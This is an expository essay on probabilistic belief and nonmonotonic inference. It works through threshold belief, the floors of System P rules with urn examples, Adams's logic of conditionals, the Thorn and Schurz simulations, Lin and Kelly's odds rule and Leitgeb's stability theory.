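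This urn obeys Or at a threshold of 0.6, but one with 50 red, 25 green and 25 blue balls does not. On learning "not blue", the observer believes "red", because 50 of the remaining 75 balls are red (0.67). The same holds on learning "not green". Every ball is either not blue or not green, so learning the disjunction of the two gives her no information, and by Or she should already believe "red". But her credence in "red" is 0.5, below the threshold. Or fails here because each red ball counts in favour of both premises, while each green or blue ball counts against only one.

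### How low a conclusion can fall

Suppose every conditional among a rule's premises has probability at least t, with t above 1/2. The rule's floor is the highest probability this guarantees for its conclusion.

For And, B is false in at most a share 1 − t of the cases where A is true, and the same holds for C. In the worst case these errors never overlap, so they add up to 2(1 − t), and B and C are both true in the remaining 2t − 1. The example urn is such a case because no ball is both green and blue. Its errors of 0.33 and 0.25 add up to 0.58, which leaves 0.42 for "red".

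Cut infers C from A when A supports B and A∧B supports C. If P(B given A) and P(C given A∧B) are both at least t, then P(C given A) is at least t², because it is at least P(B∧C given A), which is the product of the two. It equals t² when both premises have probability exactly t and C is never true without B, as "red" is never true without "not green".

With Cautious Monotony, learning B removes the cases in which B is false but may leave all the cases in which C is false, which then make up a larger share of the total. Their share was at most 1 − t, and dividing it by P(B given A), which is at least t, gives at most (1 − t)/t. C therefore keeps a probability of at least (2t − 1)/t.

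The Or rule is easiest to follow in odds. If P(C given A) is at least t, the cases of A in which C is false have at most (1 − t)/t times the probability of those in which C is true. The same goes for B. When we add the two inequalities, we count each case in which C is true at most twice. So the odds against C given A or B are at most 2(1 − t)/t, twice the limit for A or B alone, and the probability of C given A or B is at least t/(2 − t).

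Rational Monotony involves the same division as Cautious Monotony, but the divisor, P(B given A), can be much smaller. The negative premise guarantees only that the probability of ¬B given A is below t, so P(B given A) may be barely above 1 − t. The cases in which C is false can have a probability of 1 − t, so they can make up nearly all of B. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a ball is drawn at random from an urn of 1,000, of which 599 are red, 1 is green and 400 are blue. The observer believes that the ball is not blue, which has a probability of exactly 0.6, but has no opinion on whether it is red, which has a probability of 0.599. When she learns that it is not red, 401 balls remain possible, and 400 of them are blue. Her credence that the ball is not blue falls to about 0.002, and she now believes that it is blue.

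Raising the threshold doesn't help. At 0.95, for example, an urn with 9,499 red balls, 1 green and 500 blue has the same effect. The conclusion of Rational Monotony always has a positive probability, but that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

| Rule | Floor | t = 0.6 | t = 0.8 | t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 2t − 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Cut | t² | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Cautious Monotony | (2t − 1)/t | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
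| Or | t/(2 − t) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Rational Monotony | no positive floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Cautious Monotony's floor at 0.95 is really 0.947, just below the threshold.)

Drawing a ball from a small urn can give probabilities exactly at the first four floors, as these examples show for a threshold of 0.8. If the urn holds 60 red, 20 green and 20 blue balls, "not green" and "not blue" each have credence 0.8. "Red" has credence 0.6, the floor of And, and "not green" given "not blue" has credence 0.75, the floor of Cautious Monotony. With 64 red, 20 green and 16 blue balls, "not green" has credence 0.8, and so does "red" given "not green", but "red" has credence 0.64, the floor of Cut. With four red balls, one green and one blue, "red" has credence 0.8 given "not blue" and given "not green", but only about 0.67 unconditionally, the floor of Or. *Lossy inference rules and their bounds*, a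 review by Makinson and Hawthorne (2015), shows that the bounds for these four rules are in a natural sense optimal.

At a threshold of 0.6, the floor for Cautious Monotony is low enough that a belief can turn into its opposite. With 20 red, 40 green and 40 blue balls, the observer believes "not green" and "not blue", each at 0.6. If she learns that the ball is not blue, 40 of the remaining 60 balls are green, and she now believes that it is green. *Two Approaches to Belief Revision* proves that this cannot happen at any threshold above about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. Above that value, the floor, (2t − 1)/t, is higher than 1 − t, the highest credence in a claim at which she believes its negation, so she may lose the belief but won't come to believe its negation.

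Solving the formulas for the premises gives the probability that guarantees the conclusion reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, a probability of at least 0.8 for both premises is enough for And, 0.775 for Cut, 0.75 for Or, and 0.715 for Cautious Monotony.

Even Rational Monotony is safe if the belief is strong enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the observer's credence in C is 0.84. Anything whose negation she doesn't believe has a credence above 0.4. If she learns such a thing, the cases in which C is false, at most 0.16 of the total, make up less than 0.16/0.4 = 0.4 of what remains, so C stays above 0.6. In general, with a threshold of t, a belief survives such learning if its credence is at least 1 − (1 − t)². The rule has no floor only because its premise "C is believed" allows a credence as low as 0.6.

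We can also divide the loss of probability between two conclusions. Rational Monotony is equivalent to the rule that if A |~ C, then A |~ ¬B or A∧B |~ C, which has two alternative conclusions in place of the negative premise. The two conclusions cannot both be very improbable. If neither P(¬B given A) nor P(C given A∧B) is above m, then P(C given A) is at most m + (1 − m)m, so when P(C given A) is 0.8, at least one of the two is 0.55 or more. In 2012 Makinson left open whether there were interesting bounds for Rational Monotony. The later review distinguishes "distributed" from "pointed" loss for rules of this kind and gives bounds for both.

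### Rules that lose a little

Makinson calls And a "lossy" rule, by analogy with the compression of digital images, which may lose some quality each time, but only a limited amount. His criterion, which goes back to George Boole in 1854, is that the improbability of the conclusion (1 minus its probability) is never more than the sum of the improbabilities of the premises. The And rule meets this criterion, so the conjunction of two beliefs that each have probability 0.95 has an improbability of at most 0.10. The rules of System O meet a stricter standard, because their conclusion is never more improbable than the most improbable premise.

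Monotony meets neither. However close P(C given A) is to 1, if it is below 1, then P(C given A∧B) is 0 when B is ¬C. Makinson discusses an attempt by Johnson and Parikh to rescue Monotony. In a finite set of equally likely cases, if P(C given A) is above 0.95, then for almost every choice of B (99 per cent, say) P(C given A∧B) is at least 0.94. Makinson replies that one bad choice of B is enough for disaster, and that a person may make it innocently or an opponent may make it on purpose in a debate. The rule And cannot fail this badly, because if B and C each have a probability above 1/2 given A, their conjunction cannot have probability 0 given A.

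To use And responsibly, then, one has to keep accounts. Makinson gives every step in a derivation an error estimate:

- a premise has its own improbability as its error, and Reflexivity has error 0;
- a rule with one premise passes the error on unchanged;
- a rule of System O with two premises passes on the larger of their errors;
- And adds the errors of its two premises.

Induction on the length of the derivation shows that the improbability of each line is at most its error. If a derivation uses And n times, the error of the conclusion is at most n + 1 times that of the weakest premise. The conjunction of ten beliefs with probability 0.95 is therefore guaranteed a probability of at least 0.5, but with twenty such beliefs the guaranteed minimum falls to 0. Makinson advises using And in moderation, starting from premises well above the threshold.

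The threshold relation shows only that "not green" and "not blue" reach 0.6. It omits their probabilities, 0.67 and 0.75, so we lose the error that each should contribute to the next step. Attaching a number to every conditional fixes this. Parsons and Bourne (1998), in *Proof theoretic reasoning in System P*, define a proof system in which each conditional has an ε, meaning that the probability of its conclusion given its premise is at least 1 − ε.

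Their worked example concerns Linda and Steve, a mime artist. If Linda goes to a party, it will be great (ε = 0.01) and Steve will go too (ε = 0.1). If both go, it will not be noisy, because everyone will be watching Steve (ε = 0.05). Cautious Monotony gives "if Linda and Steve go, the party will be great" an ε of 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011. The And rule adds this to 0.05, so "if Linda and Steve go, the party will be great and not noisy" has an ε of about 0.061, which means a probability of at least about 0.939.

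A longer derivation shows that Linda rarely goes to parties. Parties that are not noisy are normally not great (ε = 0.1), but the parties Linda goes to are normally both great and not noisy (ε = 0.16, by Cut and And). By the rules, the probability that she goes to any particular party is therefore at most 0.26.

This bound is correct but loose. Great parties that are not noisy make up at most a tenth of all parties, and at least 84 per cent of the parties Linda goes to are of this kind, so the probability that she goes to a party is at most 0.1/0.84, or about 0.12. A derivation can use the best possible bound at every step and still not give the best bound for its conclusion.

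Gilio, in *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P*, uses algorithms based on linear programming, which find the tightest bounds that a whole set of conditionals places on a new one. He also gives exact limits in both directions for each rule. If both premises have a probability of exactly 0.8, the conclusion lies between these values:

| Rule | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
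| And | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Cut | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Cautious Monotony | 0.75 | 1 |
| Or | 0.67 | 0.89 |

With Or, as with Cut and Cautious Monotony, the conclusion can be more probable than either premise. Its probability reaches 0.89 when C fails only where A and B are both true, because each failure is then counted once in "A or B" instead of once in A and again in B.

Gilio's lower bound for Or was not well known. In 2012 Makinson had only the product of the two premise probabilities as a lower bound, 0.64 in this example, and asked whether anyone could find a tighter one. The 2015 review credits Gilio with the tighter bound.

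He also objects to the convention that everything follows from a proposition of probability 0, for which he sees no clear rationale. He treats conditional probability as basic rather than defining it as a ratio, so P(B given A) can have a value even if P(A) is 0, and P(B given A) and P(¬B given A) still add up to 1. Someone who was certain that no ball was yellow could then have ordinary conditional beliefs about a yellow ball, and could learn that a ball was yellow without believing a contradiction.

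People seem to have some sense of these limits. *Probability Logic* (2019) reviews experiments by Pfeifer and Kleiter in which participants gave intervals for the probability of a conclusion. For several rules of System P, their intervals were close to the correct ones. The review contrasts this with the common view that people cannot reason with probabilities, which rests on experiments in which many participants judged a conjunction more probable than one of its parts.

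### One missing rule

The failures of Cut, Cautious Monotony and Or come from the failure of And, because, as we have seen, all three rules follow when we add And to System O. Each derivation uses And once, and no other step loses probability. If every premise has a probability of at least 0.8, the conclusion of the And step has a probability of at least 0.6, and so does the conclusion of the whole derivation. Any floor for And is therefore a floor for the other three rules, as Makinson points out. Their own floors are higher because the derivations underestimate the probability of the conclusion. The derivation of Cautious Monotony, for example, uses Very Cautious Monotony, which ignores the gain from dividing by P(B given A).

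The link between And and Cautious Monotony also holds case by case. *Two Approaches to Belief Revision* proves that if a person's beliefs are closed under logical consequence, she never loses one by learning another. If she believes B and C, closure means that she also believes B∧C, so P(B∧C) is at least t. P(C given B) is P(B∧C) divided by P(B), which is at most 1, so P(C given B) is at least t too. The converse is false. With an urn of 55 red, 25 green and 20 blue balls and a threshold of 0.6, the observer believes "not green" and "not blue" but not "red", so And fails. "Red" has a probability of 0.73 given "not green" and 0.69 given "not blue", so each belief survives learning the other. A check of the remaining cases shows that this urn never breaks Cautious Monotony.

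Hawthorne and Makinson call conditions that divide the rules sound for probability from those sound for qualitative relations "watershed conditions". And is one, as we have seen. None of the three rules that it adds to System O could take its place:

- Cautious Monotony is too weak, since the urn with 55 red balls obeys it, along with System O, and breaks And.
- Cut and Or are too weak even together. Take the original urn at a threshold of 0.25, where A |~ B holds whenever A and B are compatible (or A is impossible). This relation obeys Cut, because if A∧B is compatible with C, then so is A, and it obeys Or for a similar reason. But "red" and "green" are each compatible with what the observer knows and not with each other, so And fails, and so does Cautious Monotony.

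Cautious Monotony yields And when combined with Cut or with Or. We have already derived And using Cut. With Or, the derivation starts from A |~ B and A |~ C and runs as follows.

1. Right Weakening gives A |~ B∨¬C. Cautious Monotony combines this with A |~ C to give A∧(B∨¬C) |~ C.
2. If B∨¬C and C are both true, so is B. Weak And lets us add the certainty B∨¬C to the conclusion of step 1, so A∧(B∨¬C) |~ B∧C.
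3. The same reasoning with B and C exchanged gives A∧(C∨¬B) |~ B∧C.
4. At least one of B∨¬C and C∨¬B is always true. Or therefore combines steps 2 and 3 into A |~ B∧C.

A critic of And who accepts System O must therefore also reject either Cautious Monotony or both Cut and Or.

Rational Monotony doesn't fit this pattern. It doesn't imply And, because the compatibility relation obeys it but violates And. If A |~ ¬B fails in that relation, A entails B, so learning B adds nothing to A. Rational Monotony doesn't follow from And either, even given all of System P. Suppose Ann considers green the most normal colour for a ball, then red, then blue, while Bob's order is red, blue, green. Each expects whatever is true in the most normal case not yet ruled out. Both obey System P, and so does the relation consisting of what they agree on, because the rules of System P are all Horn rules. They agree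 that the ball is not blue but not that it is red, since Ann expects green. Rational Monotony would then require them still to agree on "not blue" after learning "not red". But Ann still expects green, and Bob now expects blue.

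## Recovering the lost rules through near-certainty or odds

Two approaches use probability and still recover exactly the rules of System P. Ernest Adams, and later the computer scientist Judea Pearl, kept high conditional probability as the meaning of "if A, B" and changed the standard for a good inference. Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly kept credences but replaced the threshold with a comparison between rival possibilities.

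### Inference near certainty

In his 1965 paper *The Logic of Conditionals*, Adams starts from betting. A bet on "if A, B" wins if A and B are both true, loses if A is true and B is false, and lapses if A is false. He argues that such a bet is good when it is much more likely to win than to lose, even if it will most probably lapse. A person may therefore assert "if A, B" when her probability for B given A is high.

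Adams calls an inference reasonable if its conclusion can be made as close to certain as one likes by making its premises probable enough, so he needs no fixed threshold for high probability. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whatever the credences, if every premise has a conditional probability of at least 1 − δ, the conclusion has a conditional probability of at least 1 − ε. A conditional whose antecedent has probability 0 counts as certain, as it does for the threshold relation.

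The rule And meets this standard. The error of its conclusion is at most the sum of the errors of its two premises, so δ = ε/2 is always small enough. For example, if each premise has an error of at most 0.005, the conclusion has an error of at most 0.01. Cut, Cautious Monotony and Or also meet the standard, because the lower bounds on their conclusions' probabilities approach 1 as the threshold does. Monotony fails because it has no positive lower bound.

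Adams also found a test that makes no mention of probabilities. Imagine a bet on each premise and a bet on the conclusion. The inference is reasonable if, for some selection of the premises, two conditions hold in every possible situation:

- if the bet on the conclusion loses, so does at least one of the bets on the selected premises;
- if none of the bets on the selected premises loses and at least one wins, the bet on the conclusion wins.

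For And, the bet on the conclusion "if A, B∧C" loses only when A is true and B or C is false, and then the bet on one of the premises loses too. If no premise bet loses and one wins, then A, B and C are all true, so the bet on the conclusion wins. The classical rule of hypothetical syllogism fails, as Adams shows with an election between Smith and Brown. Smith will retire if Brown wins, and Brown will win if Smith dies before polling day. By the rule, Smith will therefore retire if he dies before polling day. Suppose that Smith lives, Brown wins and Smith retires. The bet on the first premise wins and the bet on the second lapses, but the bet on the conclusion lapses too, when it should win. The inference also fails from either premise alone.

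For inferences with finitely many premises, Adams gives eight rules from which every reasonable inference follows. Five are already familiar: Left Equivalence, Right Weakening, And, Or and Cut. Two routine rules are that "if A, B" holds whenever A entails B, and that an unconditional claim is equivalent to the same claim conditional on a tautology. The last rule is less familiar: if A∨B |~ C and B |~ ¬C, then A |~ C. For example, if the party will be great when John or Cathy comes, but won't be great when Cathy comes, then it will be great when John comes.

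This rule does the work of Cautious Monotony. Suppose that A |~ B and A |~ C.

1. And gives A |~ B∧C.
2. A is equivalent to (A∧B)∨(A∧¬B), so Left Equivalence gives (A∧B)∨(A∧¬B) |~ B∧C.
3. A∧¬B entails ¬(B∧C), so A∧¬B |~ ¬(B∧C).
4. The new rule, applied to steps 2 and 3, gives A∧B |~ B∧C, and Right Weakening gives A∧B |~ C.

Adams's logic is therefore System P, which Kraus and colleagues reached a quarter century later by ranking situations as more or less normal. The list is complete only for finite sets of premises, because some conclusions follow from an infinite set but not from any finite part of it.

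Adams shows that if the premises have probability 1, "if A, B" obeys the ordinary logic of the material conditional ¬A∨B. He uses this to explain why mathematicians, who demand proof, can treat conditionals as material without error, while people who assert things on weaker grounds cannot. The familiar classical rules can't be recovered gradually, because adding either hypothetical syllogism or contraposition (from "if A, B" to "if not B, not A") to the eight rules brings back every classically valid inference, including the absurd ones. For instance, "John will arrive on the 10 o'clock plane" would imply that if he is not on that plane, he will be on the 11 o'clock.

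### Why Rational Monotony stays out

One premise of Rational Monotony is that a person does *not* believe ¬B on learning A, and Adams's language cannot express this. Adams takes the denial of "if A, not B" to be the assertion of "if A, B". On that reading, the rule becomes Cautious Monotony, which he accepts.

If the premise means only that the person is not nearly certain of ¬B, as Lehmann and Magidor intend, the rule fails however high the threshold. Its conclusion can still be very improbable, as in the example of the urns with a single green ball.

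### Beliefs that are not near-certain

Requiring near-certainty for belief avoids the lottery paradox in its usual form. If someone knows that one ticket will win a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, their credences that each ticket will lose cannot all be above 0.999, so the claims "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on cannot all approach certainty together with the claim that one ticket will win. Pearl calls a set of conditionals ε-consistent if they can all approach certainty together, and this set is not. The And rule therefore cannot derive a contradiction here from claims that are all nearly certain.

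But for any threshold short of 1, some lottery is large enough that each ticket's chance of losing exceeds it. If a person counts 0.999 as near enough to certain, each ticket in a lottery of a million meets her standard. Adams's definition guarantees that some δ is small enough, but not that anyone's beliefs are that close to certain. Most beliefs that people act on, such as those about tomorrow's weather or who will come to a party, have probabilities well below 1.

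Adams showed that a conclusion follows in System P exactly when, for all credences, its improbability is no greater than the sum of the premises' improbabilities. Thorn and Schurz (2016), in *Qualitative probabilistic inference under varied entropy levels*, call this a less known element of his work. The result does not involve a limit, so it applies to a credence of 0.8 as well as to one of 0.999. If A |~ B has credence 0.8 and A∧B |~ C has credence 0.9, then A |~ C has credence at least 0.7. The bound specific to Cut is slightly higher, at 0.72. Each premise counts only once in the sum, so Adams's bound is tighter than the one from Makinson's line-by-line accounting when a derivation reuses a premise.

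The guarantee still runs out, for example with ten premises at 0.9, so the objection still applies in a milder form. At ordinary levels of confidence, System P is reliable for short arguments from strong premises, but it does not justify believing everything that follows from one's beliefs taken together.

Another reply is that System P can hold without exception at an ordinary threshold if credences are "big-stepped", meaning that each possibility is more probable than all the less probable ones together. Take an urn with 60 red, 25 green, 10 blue and 5 yellow balls. Red balls are 60 of the 100, green balls are 25 of the 40 that are not red, and blue balls are 10 of the 15 that are neither red nor green. These steps are big enough for a threshold of 0.6. Whatever the observer learns about the colour, the most probable colour left has a credence of at least 0.6, and the others together have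 at most 0.4. So A |~ B holds exactly when B is true of the most probable colour compatible with A. If two beliefs are both true of that colour, their conjunction is too, which gives And. The rest of System P also holds.

Such a person also obeys Rational Monotony. If she doesn't believe ¬B on learning A, then B is true of the most probable colour in A, and that colour remains the most probable after she also learns B. Adams's logic lacks the rule because a conclusion must hold for everyone who accepts the premises. Ann and Bob could each have big-stepped credences that fit their rankings of the colours, but what they agreed on violated Rational Monotony.

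Big-stepped credences are a strong requirement, however. The example urn doesn't produce them, since 42 balls are red and 58 are not, and neither does a fair lottery or a crime with two equally likely suspects. They also rule out suspended judgement. When the observer of the urn with 60 red balls learns any A to which she gives some credence, she believes either B or ¬B for every B, whereas Eva holds, plausibly, that a person can have no opinion on a conditional question. Big-stepped credences show that System P is compatible with a threshold of 0.6, but this gives no reason to expect anyone to have them.

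### What stronger rules gain and cost

Credences need not meet the conditions under which System P is reliable. Paul Thorn and Gerhard Schurz used simulations to study how often reasoning by System P goes wrong in practice, and how much one loses by staying with System O. They compared both systems with two bolder ones, which add conclusions that the premises do not guarantee.

Pearl's System Z is the more moderate of them. It ranks each possibility as normal as the premises allow, and accepts "if A, B" when B is true in all the most normal possibilities in which A is true. Suppose the premises are that birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly. A possibility that violates none of these is fully normal, a bird that doesn't fly is one step less normal, and a penguin that flies or isn't a bird is two steps less normal. The most normal male birds fly, so System Z accepts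 "male birds fly". System P does not, because the premises leave open that male birds are exceptions. The most normal penguins are birds that don't fly, so System Z doesn't conclude that penguins fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Defeasible Reasoning* explain that System Z results from adding to Adams's logic the axiom that corresponds to Rational Monotony. The boldest system, QC (for "quasi-classical"), treats every conditional as a material one and so brings back Monotony.

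Each run of the 2016 simulations began with four yes-or-no variables, which give sixteen possibilities, and a random probability distribution over them. The program then picked three conditionals at random from those with a probability of at least 0.9 and gave them, with their probabilities, to all four systems. Antecedents and consequents had to be conjunctions of the variables or their negations, with no variable occurring twice in a conditional, which left 464 possible conditionals. Each system drew every conclusion it could and attached a lower bound to its probability. For System O, the bound was the probability of the least probable premise it needed. For the others, it was 1 minus the summed improbabilities of the premises. That bound is guaranteed for System P but not for System Z or QC. It holds for System Z if, for example, the premises are no more liable to exceptions in the cases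 that the conclusion is about.

Thorn and Schurz repeated this 1,000 times at each of seven levels of entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Here it runs from 0, when one possibility is certain, to 4, when all sixteen are equally likely. Fully random distributions, which they used in earlier work, have an average entropy of about 2.88.

They scored the conclusions in several ways. On a strict score, a conclusion with bound r earns r if the true probability is at least r, and otherwise loses the amount by which r exceeds it. A betting score gives the expected winnings of someone who buys a conditional bet on the conclusion whenever the bet's randomly set price is below r. The table gives each system's average total per run, counting only the conclusions that weaker systems don't draw.

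| | Conclusions (entropy 3) | Bound too high (entropy 3) | Strict score (entropy 3) | Strict score (entropy 1) | Betting score (entropy 3) | Betting score (entropy 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System O | 3.12 | 0 | 2.94 | 4.42 | 0.47 | 1.64 |
| Added by P | 0.2 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Added by Z | 23.2 | 16.0 | 3.7 | −4.0 | 1.29 | 3.22 |
| Added by QC | 20.9 | 20.2 | −9.9 | −26.5 | −0.03 | −0.08 |

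Three of System O's 3.12 conclusions are the premises themselves, so it infers almost nothing new at this entropy, and System P adds about one further conclusion every five runs. The added conclusions are good. In *Ampliative Inference Under Varied Entropy Levels*, Thorn and Schurz's conference version of the same study, they had an average strict score of 0.87 each at entropy 3, compared with 0.94 for System O's conclusions. But the study's design limits what we can infer about the rules that separate the two systems, because three randomly chosen conditionals seldom have enough in common for And or Cut to combine them, and the ban on disjunctions excluded Or altogether. These rules would be more useful to someone reasoning about a single topic from premises chosen for their relevance to it.

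Most of the bounds that System Z adds are too high, though often not by much. They miss the true probability by 0.14 on average at entropy 3 and by 0.36 at entropy 1, while QC's additions miss by about 0.5 at both. Thorn and Schurz (2013) suspected that their earlier measures were biased against QC, so in *A Utility Based Evaluation of Logico-Probabilistic Systems* they introduced the betting score, which favors bold conclusions more. It gave QC's extra conclusions a positive total in many settings, but guesses that ignored the premises, such as a bound of 1/2 for every conditional, scored higher per conclusion. System Z's additions did better than the guesses. Thorn and Schurz conclude that it is always reasonable to reason by O and P, never by QC, and usually by System Z unless the entropy is low.

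Bamber (1996), in *Entailment in Probability of Thresholded Generalizations*, defends a close relative of System Z on the grounds that, if the premises are nearly certain, its conclusions hold in nearly every probability distribution that satisfies the premises. The simulations suggest that when premises have a probability of 0.9 instead, conclusions that go beyond System P are often useful, but their stated probabilities are usually too high.

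### Ruling out by odds

Lin and Kelly (2012) took up a rule that Isaac Levi proposed in the 1990s. It starts from a question, such as the colour of the ball, with a finite list of answers, exactly one of which is true. A person rules out an answer when some other answer is more than q times as probable, where q is a fixed number of at least 1. She then believes whatever is true under all the remaining answers.

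For the example urn, let q be 1.5. Red is 42/25, or 1.68, times as probable as blue, so she rules out blue. Red is only 1.27 times as probable as green, so green remains. She believes that the ball is not blue and whatever follows from that, but nothing more. With a threshold of 0.6 she also believed that it was not green, and the two beliefs together imply that it is red, which has a probability of only 0.42.

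A q of 1.5 corresponds to a threshold of 0.6, because if red is more than 1.5 times as probable as blue, the probability of red given "red or blue" is above 0.6. The odds rule in effect applies a threshold when comparing two answers at a time, and gives up testing each proposition's own probability.

The rule eliminates answers from a list, and a proposition is believed if it is true on every remaining answer. Beliefs are therefore closed under logical consequence. If B and C are each true on every remaining answer, so is B∧C, along with everything the two entail. Beliefs also cannot contradict one another, because the most probable answer can never be eliminated.

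Revision is just as simple, because conditionalisation preserves the ratios between the remaining answers, so learning something never changes which answers beat which. The credences fix an ordering (here, red beats blue, and green neither beats nor loses to either), and learning restricts it to the answers still open. If the observer learns "not green", she believes "red", because red still beats blue. If she learns "not blue", only red and green remain, and she has no opinion between them. She could discard the numbers, keep the ordering, and still work out what to believe after learning anything about the colour.

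The ordering also explains why the rest of System P holds.

- **Or.** Suppose C is to be believed on learning A, and also on learning B. Take any answer that survives on learning A∨B, and suppose it belongs to A. It would also survive on learning A alone, when it has fewer rivals, so C is true under it. The same goes for answers in B.
- **Cautious Monotony and Cut.** Suppose she believes B on learning A. Learning B as well removes only answers that she had already ruled out. Their removal readmits nothing, because if green had ruled out blue and red had ruled out green, red would be more than q times as probable as blue as well. The survivors stay the same, and so do her beliefs.

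Lin also proved the converse, that System P is complete for the odds rule. An inference from finitely many conditionals holds for all questions and all credences if and only if System P yields it. If System P does not yield an inference, then by a result of Lehmann and Magidor, some ranking of possibilities by normality makes the premises true and the conclusion false. If equally normal possibilities have the same credence, and those on each level are more than q times as probable as those on the next less normal level, the odds rule selects exactly the most normal possibilities, so the inference fails for it too.

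Rational Monotony fails again. If the observer did not believe the ball was red and then learns that it is not, the odds between green and blue are 1.32, and she gives up her belief that the ball is not blue. The observer who follows the Lockean thesis does the same in this case.

### Which question, and how probable an answer?

Her beliefs depend on how she divides the possibilities. Suppose half of the red balls are marked X and half Y, and she asks for the colour and the letter together. The answers are now red with X (0.21), red with Y (0.21), green (0.33) and blue (0.25). Green is 1.57 times as probable as either red answer, so she rules out both and believes that the ball is *not red*. When she asked only about colour, red was the most probable answer and she ruled out blue. Her credences in the three colours are the same in both cases. If she asks which of the 100 balls it is, each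 has a probability of 0.01, so she rules out none and believes only what she is certain of.

Lin and Kelly reply that any rule with comparable virtues must depend on the question, and they prove theorems to the effect that acceptance rules which don't are trivial. The urn illustrates the idea behind such results. Suppose a rule goes by credences alone, gives closed and consistent beliefs, and returns the same beliefs whatever the question. When the question is which ball it is, the rule must treat the 100 equally probable answers alike. It can't rule out all of them, since the beliefs would then be inconsistent, so it rules out none. Believing "not blue" would rule out 25 balls, so the observer doesn't believe it. Since the question makes no difference, she doesn't believe it when she asks about colour either. The Lockean thesis is independent of the question, but it doesn't guarantee closure.

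Given this argument, a defender of the odds rule must accept that belief is always an answer to some question. That is plausible for a detective with a list of suspects, but harder to accept for someone who asks about colours and letters together and thereby loses the right to think that the ball may be red.

The rule also allows belief at very low probability. Suppose one answer has a credence of 0.02 and 98 others have 0.01 each. If q is 1.5, the rule eliminates all the rivals, because the leading answer is twice as probable as each of them. The person then believes an answer that she thinks is 98 per cent likely to be false. Anyone who thinks belief requires high credence will find this worse than anything the threshold relation does.

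Lin and Kelly treat a person's beliefs as a simplified representation of her credences, not as a report of which propositions have high credence. Their main requirement is that her beliefs change in step with her credences as she learns. The odds rule meets this requirement, and Mierzewski notes that they have shown AGM revision cannot meet it under plausible assumptions. On this view, a belief with a credence of 0.02 can fairly represent which answer is most probable, though it would be a poor basis for a bet.

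Their rule can also be made safer by raising q, which need not be 1.5. With n answers, the rule excludes at most n − 1, each less than 1/q times as probable as the most probable answer. The remaining answers therefore have a total probability of at least q/(q + n − 1), so a q of n − 1 or more guarantees that every belief is more probable than not. For the three colours, q = 2 is enough, but for the 99 answers q must be at least 98. With q = 98, a person could be 97 times as confident in one answer as in another and still not rule the other out.

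## Recovering closed beliefs through stably high probability

The odds rule gives beliefs that are closed under logical consequence, but it allows a person to believe something that she thinks is 98 per cent likely to be false. Hannes Leitgeb, a philosopher at LMU Munich, proposed a rule that also gives closed beliefs but makes every belief more probable than not. Under his rule, all of a person's beliefs taken together should be probable, and should stay probable if she learns anything compatible with them.

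### Probability that stays high

Leitgeb (2012), in *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, calls a proposition stable at a threshold t if its probability is above t given any evidence that is compatible with it and has positive probability. The threshold can be 1/2 or higher. The notion is close to what Brian Skyrms called resiliency in the 1970s.

Suppose there are finitely many possibilities, each with positive probability. To find out whether a proposition X is stable, we need to check only the evidence that lowers its probability most while remaining compatible with it. This evidence rules out everything in X except its least probable possibility, and rules out nothing outside X. If that possibility has probability p and everything outside X has total probability r, the evidence changes the probability of X to p/(p + r). This is above the threshold t exactly when p is more than t/(1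 − t) times r. So X is stable if and only if each possibility in it has more than t/(1 − t) times the total probability outside it. The factor is 1 for a threshold of 1/2, 1.5 for 0.6 and 3 for 0.75.

For the urn with 42 red, 33 green and 25 blue balls and a threshold of 1/2, "red" is not stable, because its probability is 0.42, against 0.58 for "not red". "Not blue" is stable, because even its less probable colour, green, is more probable than blue (0.33 against 0.25). Of the evidence consistent with it, "not red" lowers its probability the most, from 0.75 to 0.57. At a threshold of 0.6, "not blue" is no longer stable, because green would need a probability above 0.375. The only stable proposition is then the certain one, that the ball is red, green or blue.

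### A strongest stable proposition

Of any two stable propositions, one entails the other. Suppose that X and Y were stable and neither entailed the other. Then some possibility x would be in X but not in Y, and some y in Y but not in X. Since y is outside X, x would have to be more probable than y. Since x is outside Y, y would have to be more probable than x. Both cannot be true, so stable propositions form a chain, and with finitely many possibilities the chain has a strongest member. (This ignores the contradiction, which is stable only because no evidence is compatible with it.)

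Leitgeb illustrates the chain with seven possibilities, whose probabilities are 0.54, 0.342, 0.058, 0.03994, 0.018, 0.002 and 0.00006. At a threshold of 1/2, the set containing only the most probable possibility is stable, as are the sets of the first two, four, five, six and seven. The set of the first three is not stable, because the third has a probability of 0.058, less than the 0.06 total for the remaining four. At a threshold of 0.75, the strongest stable proposition contains the first five possibilities and has a probability of about 0.998, so belief can require near-certainty even at a modest threshold.

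The stability rule, which Leitgeb introduced in 2013, is to believe exactly what follows from the strongest stable proposition. These beliefs are closed, because anything that follows from them together also follows from that proposition. They are consistent, because the strongest stable proposition has a probability above t and so isn't a contradiction. Each belief also has a credence above t, because it is at least as probable as the proposition it follows from. But a credence above t doesn't guarantee belief. At a threshold of 1/2, the observer of the urn doesn't believe "not green", though her credence in it is 0.67.

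### Leitgeb's case for stability

Leitgeb argues that two starting points lead to stability, one of which is the Lockean thesis together with closure. Suppose a person believes exactly what follows from some proposition B, whose probability is above 1/2. Leitgeb proves that she obeys the Lockean thesis, with P(B) as the threshold, if and only if B is stable at 1/2. The proof is short when there are finitely many possibilities.

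- If B is stable, anything she doesn't believe leaves out some possibility in B. That possibility is more probable than everything outside B, so what she doesn't believe is less probable than B.
- If B is not stable, some possibility in B is no more probable than everything outside B. Exchange that possibility for everything outside B. The result is at least as probable as B but doesn't follow from it, so it reaches the threshold and she doesn't believe it.

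With a threshold of 0.6, the observer of the urn believes "not green" and "not blue" but not their conjunction. With a threshold of 0.75, she believes only "not blue" and what follows from it, so her beliefs are closed. The Lockean thesis and closure are therefore compatible if the threshold may depend on the credences. This is a concession, because a threshold chosen to suit the contents of the urn is no longer just a standard for how much confidence belief requires.

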